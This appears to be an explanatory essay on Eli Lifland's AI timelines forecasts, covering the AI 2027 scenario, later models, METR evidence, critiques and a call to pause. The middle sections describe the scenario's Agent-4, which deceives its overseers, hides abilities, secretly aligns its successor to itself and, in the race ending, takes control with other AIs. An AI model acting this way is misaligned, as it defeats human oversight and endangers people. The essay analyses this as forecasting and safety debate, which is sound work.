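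They then listed the gaps between such an AI and a Superhuman Coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of AI progress. The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied independent estimates. These are the median estimates in months:

| Gap | What the AI must be able to handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
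| Engineering complexity | Files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Thirty times as many agents as engineers, each thirty times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
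| Everything else | Obstacles nobody has listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's figures add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. The feedback gap accounts for much of the difference. Lifland thought an AI that could manage long projects with tests would not find it very hard to manage them without tests, because long projects already include many vague steps. But he noted that AI had repeatedly surprised him on tasks that are easy to check, while its effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. That is a good reason for a wide range, and his estimate for the feedback gap ran from less than one month to 45 months.

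The simulation gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for a Superhuman Coder. Adding 42 months to saturation in 2026 would give a later date, around 2030, mostly because it leaves out the speedup in progress that the simulation includes. Lifland assumed that AI would make algorithmic progress 5 to 60 percent faster at saturation than in 2024, and about 8.5 times faster by the time a Superhuman Coder arrived. Only half of overall progress in the model came from algorithms, and the rest came from more computing power. The model also halved the growth of computing power from 2029, when companies might no longer be able to increase their spending so quickly.

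### Why Lifland stayed at 2030

The models' medians were earlier than Lifland's all-things-considered forecast, which also accounted for what the models leave out. The table gives medians for a Superhuman Coder, with 80 percent intervals in brackets.

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
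| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland thought the models might rest on confused reasoning, use a poor framework or miss something important. He also thought that other models and rules of thumb implied later dates overall. Doubt of this kind moves a forecaster's median even if they mostly trust the model. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 and an alternative gives 10 percent. A forecaster who gives the model two-thirds of the weight and the alternative one-third gets a combined chance of about 37 percent, so their median is later than 2028.

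He then added a year to get from a Superhuman Coder to AGI, which brought him to 2031. The gap is so short because the takeoff forecast published with the scenario estimates how long humans alone would need to reach the next milestone, then divides that time by how much AI speeds them up. In an example Lifland gave from memory, three years of human research takes about seven months at five times the normal speed.

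A scenario in which all of this happens by the end of 2027 was therefore much faster than Lifland's median, but it was close to the mode. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, 2027 was the most likely year for a Superhuman Coder, even though the median was almost two years later. At the launch, Alexander (2025) explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and that it would have been annoying to change. He suggested on his blog that people read the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of things moving at least that quickly. But the scenario's title gave a year and no probability, and many readers took it as a prediction for that year.

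### Why the scenario's AIs become misaligned

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-3 becomes a Superhuman Coder in March 2027. Its successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research by September, but it is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain wrote down for it. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this to Agent-4's training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. OpenBrain also gives it some training in honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that training can't distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goals that earned the highest scores, and complies with its other instructions much as a profit-seeking executive complies with regulations.

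In the AXRP interview, Lifland described this as a progression. Early systems are too weak for their goals to matter much. Training then teaches them to please people, because people reward answers that sound good. Later systems pursue outcomes that humans don't want, and training only partly removes this tendency. By the time of Agent-4, the AI is deliberately deceiving the people in charge of it.

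The authors also had to choose what the AI would want. They listed possible goals and picked one in which an AI with many competing drives reflects on them and comes to value power and resources. This is instrumental convergence, one of the two ideas in Lifland's 2022 argument, except that the AI values power and resources for their own sake rather than as means to other goals. Lifland recalled giving this outcome perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and said that any specific goal would have been unlikely.

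Filan asked how the team had decided that alignment would go badly. Lifland said it was probably the team's median view when they started, and that he was "generally confused" about the chance of alignment going well. They had no model for alignment like the ones they had for timelines. He had since tried a very simple one, in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company spends on alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. He thought the hard part was working out which goals a given training process would produce, and nobody knew how to do that.

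AI 2027 supports its claims about risk much less well than its dates. The timelines models have shaky inputs, but a critic can change them and see how the forecast dates change. The misalignment story describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't establish how often it would operate.

### Successors and takeover

In AI 2027, Agent-4 stays with its maker, OpenBrain, unlike the dangerous AIs in many earlier stories, which escape. It stays because OpenBrain has far more computing power than an escaped AI could seize unnoticed, and will put Agent-4 to work designing the next system, Agent-5. Agent-4 is supposed to align Agent-5 with OpenBrain's written rules, but it secretly works to align Agent-5 with itself.

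Filan objected that if humans find it hard to align an AI, an AI should find it hard too. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are related. But Agent-4 has hundreds of thousands of copies working much faster than people, and he guessed that it could put at least a thousand times as much effort into the problem as human researchers, after adjusting for quality. It also hides some of its abilities to gain time. He suggested that copying existing goals might be easier than instilling new ones, or that any powerful AI might come to want power without anyone arranging it.

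Filan pointed out a flaw in the last suggestion. An Agent-5 that wants power for itself doesn't help Agent-4, which might lose out to it. Lifland conceded the point. In the scenario, Agent-4 has to give Agent-5 the specific goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. An AI that couldn't do this would have a much stronger reason to escape or resist being replaced.

Lifland's main answer, greater effort, implies that enough good research can solve alignment. The danger then depends on whether humans finish that research before handing the work to an AI they can't trust. The outcome of the slowdown ending depends on this. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, shuts down Agent-4 and builds less capable systems that reason in readable English, so that researchers can see when something is wrong. This approach works within a few months. Lifland said the team had tried to write a good ending in which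 alignment took longer, but couldn't find realistic politics that would allow a longer delay. Even the ending they published relies on luck, and leaves a small group of officials and executives with enormous power.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Its successor, Agent-5, is so useful that the company and then the government rely on its advice, and by the end of 2027 humans have lost any realistic chance of regaining control. Over the next two years the AIs direct the construction of robots and factories. American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint successor that serves their own goals, while both governments believe it will serve humanity. In mid-2030 this joint successor releases biological weapons.

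Filan questioned the assumption that one company leads. With three equally good companies, a misaligned AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland agreed that this would spread power more widely, but he thought that the government might still favour one company and that competition could make everyone less willing to slow down. He had come to think that a close race was more likely than the one in AI 2027. He pointed to Steven Veld's later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain.

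Filan also asked why a superintelligence would wait more than two years to act. Lifland replied that it would lose very little by waiting and would want to be sure it could survive without human workers. He admitted that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

He was less sure that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. He put the chance at under 50 percent, and said many of the authors had been close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. Keeping humans alive would take very little of a superintelligence's resources, so even a slight concern for them might be enough. This lowers the chance of extinction but not the AI risk level, which also counts a permanent loss of control. In the scenario, humans lose control more than two years before anyone dies.

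## Later, then much sooner, mid-2025 to November 2026

Lifland revised the time-horizon model, the simpler of the two April 2025 models, within about a month. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, who list both versions, the median for a Superhuman Coder moved from 2027 to 2029, and the revised 80 percent interval ran from 2026 to 2052. Lifland's forecasts kept moving later for the rest of the year.

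In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the models. Titotal's main objection was that they needed much better support for assuming that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially. Under that assumption, the starting horizon has no effect on when the horizon becomes infinite. Someone who believed that the AI of 2025 could manage only one-second tasks would get the same date as someone who started from 15 minutes, which makes the forecast hard to test against what AI can do today.

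titotal also found that a graph the team had shared did not show the curve their model produced. The team later admitted the error, and the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a measure of its size. METR's 80 percent time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model, among those fast enough to match the scenario. Against the misdrawn curve, it had grown at only 0.66 times the pace. The mistake made the forecast look more aggressive than it was.

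Lifland agreed with some of the critique and promised several changes to the write-up, but still disagreed with titotal about method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar position in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He called the objections excellent but thought titotal was holding a forecast to the standards of a physics model. That is a fair defence of publishing rough models, but it doesn't justify the growth assumption. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) themselves counted disagreement over faster-than-exponential growth among the method's "huge weaknesses". Lifland had at least set his own forecast later than his models' dates, and in August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had.

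In July 2025, METR published a randomized trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

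The trial was small, and people who know a codebase very well have less to gain from help. Its result still fit poorly with a forecast in which AI was already speeding up AI research. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured also matters for later forecasts, because several rely on staff reporting their own speed-up. Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 that month.

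### The AI Futures Model

In November he moved it again, to 2035, this time because of a new model. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner published the model on 31 December. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains why they didn't simply defer to experts. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median for AGI of either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, while people at Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about 2027 and 2028.

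The model has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an Automated Coder (AC), at which point the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute this requires, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and simulates how quickly companies will reach it. The first version set the requirement from METR's time horizons.
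2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does the research that improves AI. Progress accelerates if AI systems get better at finding new ideas faster than those ideas get harder to find.

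The new model gave later dates mainly because it assumed a smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032, later than the 2030 date he had expected for a Superhuman Coder, even though the Automated Coder is a weaker milestone.

Kokotajlo and colleagues had added a note to AI 2027 on 22 November clarifying that 2027 had been their mode, not their median. Some press reports nevertheless compared the old mode in the title with the new medians. For Lifland, that comparison suggests a delay of eight years, but his median had moved by four.

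### The first moves back

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Overall, the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but they reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the AI Futures Project estimated the real gap between the top American companies at two months or less.

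At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the year between automated coding and superintelligence would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which pushed the dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the 65 percent averages very different measures, including company valuations and the size of training runs. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up human work, is the measure closest to automated research, and it was well behind the scenario. The team had lowered its estimate of early-2025 uplift so much that its new estimate for the end of that year was close to its original one for the start of the scenario.

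On 2 April Lifland moved his Automated Coder median from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mostly to METR's time horizons. METR's new version of these measurements showed a steeper trend, and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Lifland shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5, the figure he and Jurkovic had used a year earlier. Sales of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code also supported an earlier date, with annualised revenue passing $2.5 billion nine months after its release. His median for TED-AI, the milestone he uses for his AGI dates, moved about a year and a half earlier.

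### Measuring uplift

By August the team preferred another method to time horizons. The team estimates the current uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies, then subtracts one and assumes the remainder grows exponentially. It subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

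The advantage of using uplift is that people disagree much less about what uplift an Automated Coder implies than about what time horizon it needs, but uplift is hard to measure. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. METR's newer study of developers, from February 2026, found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between these estimates. Lifland and colleagues report that his five-month doubling time was partly a concession to Lifland, who thought growth was slower.

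The team also tried a third method, based on the revenue of AI companies. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which made the team more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three. Lifland and his co-authors also disclosed that he had seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his own inputs.

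Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was now January 2030, with a 10 percent chance by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. He had again set his dates later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. The team also raised its estimate of actual progress, to between 70 and 90 percent of the pace AI 2027 predicted. From this update onward, its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not count against them. Earlier forecasts had left unclear whether they assumed this.

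Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, more than two years before Lifland's. When a reader asked why they differed, someone, apparently Lifland, replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that the biggest difference outside the model's inputs was "a pure vibes-level difference" about how soon coding agents would get there.

### The update of 10 November 2026

On 5 November METR published an assessment of AI research inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

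The conversion is consistent with multiplying speed-ups together. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it contributes a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74, and other causes contribute the remaining factor of about 1.15. Taking 80 percent of the extra speed would instead give 1.8. The difference is small compared with METR's own uncertainty. If AI's share is 80 percent, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.4.

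A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress is much larger than a 1.7-fold increase in each employee's productivity, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and more productive staff don't add to it. That speed-up put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

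The authors then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of AI capabilities | July or December 2027 |
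| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method runs the existing model many times and keeps only the simulations that show the speed-up METR's figures imply. If the simulations must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the method gives a later date, because the recent growth then looks less steep.

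All the authors, including Lifland, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would surpass the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent, and Lifland's is somewhere in that range. Even 35 percent would be a large change for him, because less than three months earlier he gave only an even chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030.

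Whether such a large change is justified depends on how much the authors should have trusted their model before the report. If they had given the speed-up a 4 percent chance, and METR had a 60 percent chance of reporting it if it was real and a 10 percent chance of reporting it by mistake, the report would have raised the chance that it was real to only 20 percent. To go much higher, they have to trust METR more or their old model less. They chose at least partly to distrust the model and looked for reasons why it had been wrong, but they call that analysis highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. Their distrust also weakens the February 2027 estimate, which depends on the few simulations in which the model matched METR's figure. The methods aren't independent either, since several use data from Anthropic.

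### Objections to the new dates

Before writing *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he then became less comfortable with them. One of his objections concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect general superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI may soon automate AI research. They doubt that this will be enough, because AI also needs data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds their view plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to join the debate. This objection does not affect the SAR forecast, but it is a good reason to keep the TED-AI forecast well below the SAR one.

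He also questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training was not a large part of the explanation, but it did not rule out computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of that when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubling the growth of experimental computing power makes progress 1.24 times as fast. That is about 31 percent of a twofold acceleration by the same multiplying method as before, and more than METR left for all other causes combined. AI would still account for a factor of about 1.6. Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important, in which case each would account for a factor of about 1.4.

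That would be a smaller surprise, but still a large effect. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the computing power's effect is also due to AI. The cause matters mainly for what happens next, because a company can move computing power into experiments only until it has none left to take from other uses. The straight-line forecast of research taste has the same weakness, since it holds only if the recent pace lasts, whether or not AI caused that pace.

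Tadepalli's other evidence concerns how much AI speeds up people's work. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster in October 2026, though METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In Greenblatt's model, an overall speed-up of about 1.6 times requires AI to make researchers seven times faster. Tadepalli calculates that with that sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up frontier AI, which he doubts its researchers would accept. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their computing power, to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. That implies they work only about 1.3 times faster.

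The OpenAI survey is a useful check on the Slack polls, and METR's 2025 trial had already shown how badly people can misjudge their own speed. But the survey compares new AI with AI from about a year before, so it leaves out the gains researchers had already made from GPT-5.2. It also covers a different company. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher than 1.3, but not by very much. He adds that Google DeepMind has recently caught up in public models, which would be surprising if stronger internal AI were already helping its rivals get further ahead.

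*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, METR's trend implies a time horizon 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times longer than Google found. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland had already allowed for the messiness of real work in April 2025, and the November forecasts rely much less on time horizons. Naam's figures are still a reason not to assume that AI can do a researcher's whole job because it does well on tidy tasks.

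Mowshowitz accepted more of the update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 under 50 percent, "but not so far under 50%". Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thought many people were correcting too late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months. His position seems the most reasonable of these. METR's report is strong evidence that AI research is speeding up, but the exact speedup is uncertain, and small differences in it change the forecast date a great deal.

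### The call to pause

In the November update, Lifland and colleagues also write that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development. They would prefer all the companies to pause together and governments to follow with an international agreement.

Their main reason is that companies are not on track to align such a system. A company would probably use the system to design its successors even if the system had the wrong goals, which is the danger Agent-4 poses in AI 2027. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the system itself. An American company that builds it first might therefore keep its lead only briefly, which weakens the usual argument for racing.

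The November forecast made the matter more urgent, but Lifland already supported slowing down and had been working on such policies before METR's report. On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he wrote with Kokotajlo and four others, and described it as the "least bad plan we currently know of". On 5 August he and four co-authors followed it with *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation.

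Lifland and his co-authors give probabilities for dates in their case for a pause, but not for catastrophe. The 35 or 40 percent that Lifland gave for a misalignment catastrophe in early 2023 is too old to represent his view in 2026. He did not disagree when Filan said in the AXRP interview that the authors thought the race ending more likely than the slowdown. But he said they had written the second ending partly because they feared that a single ending would make them seem more confident of disaster than they were.
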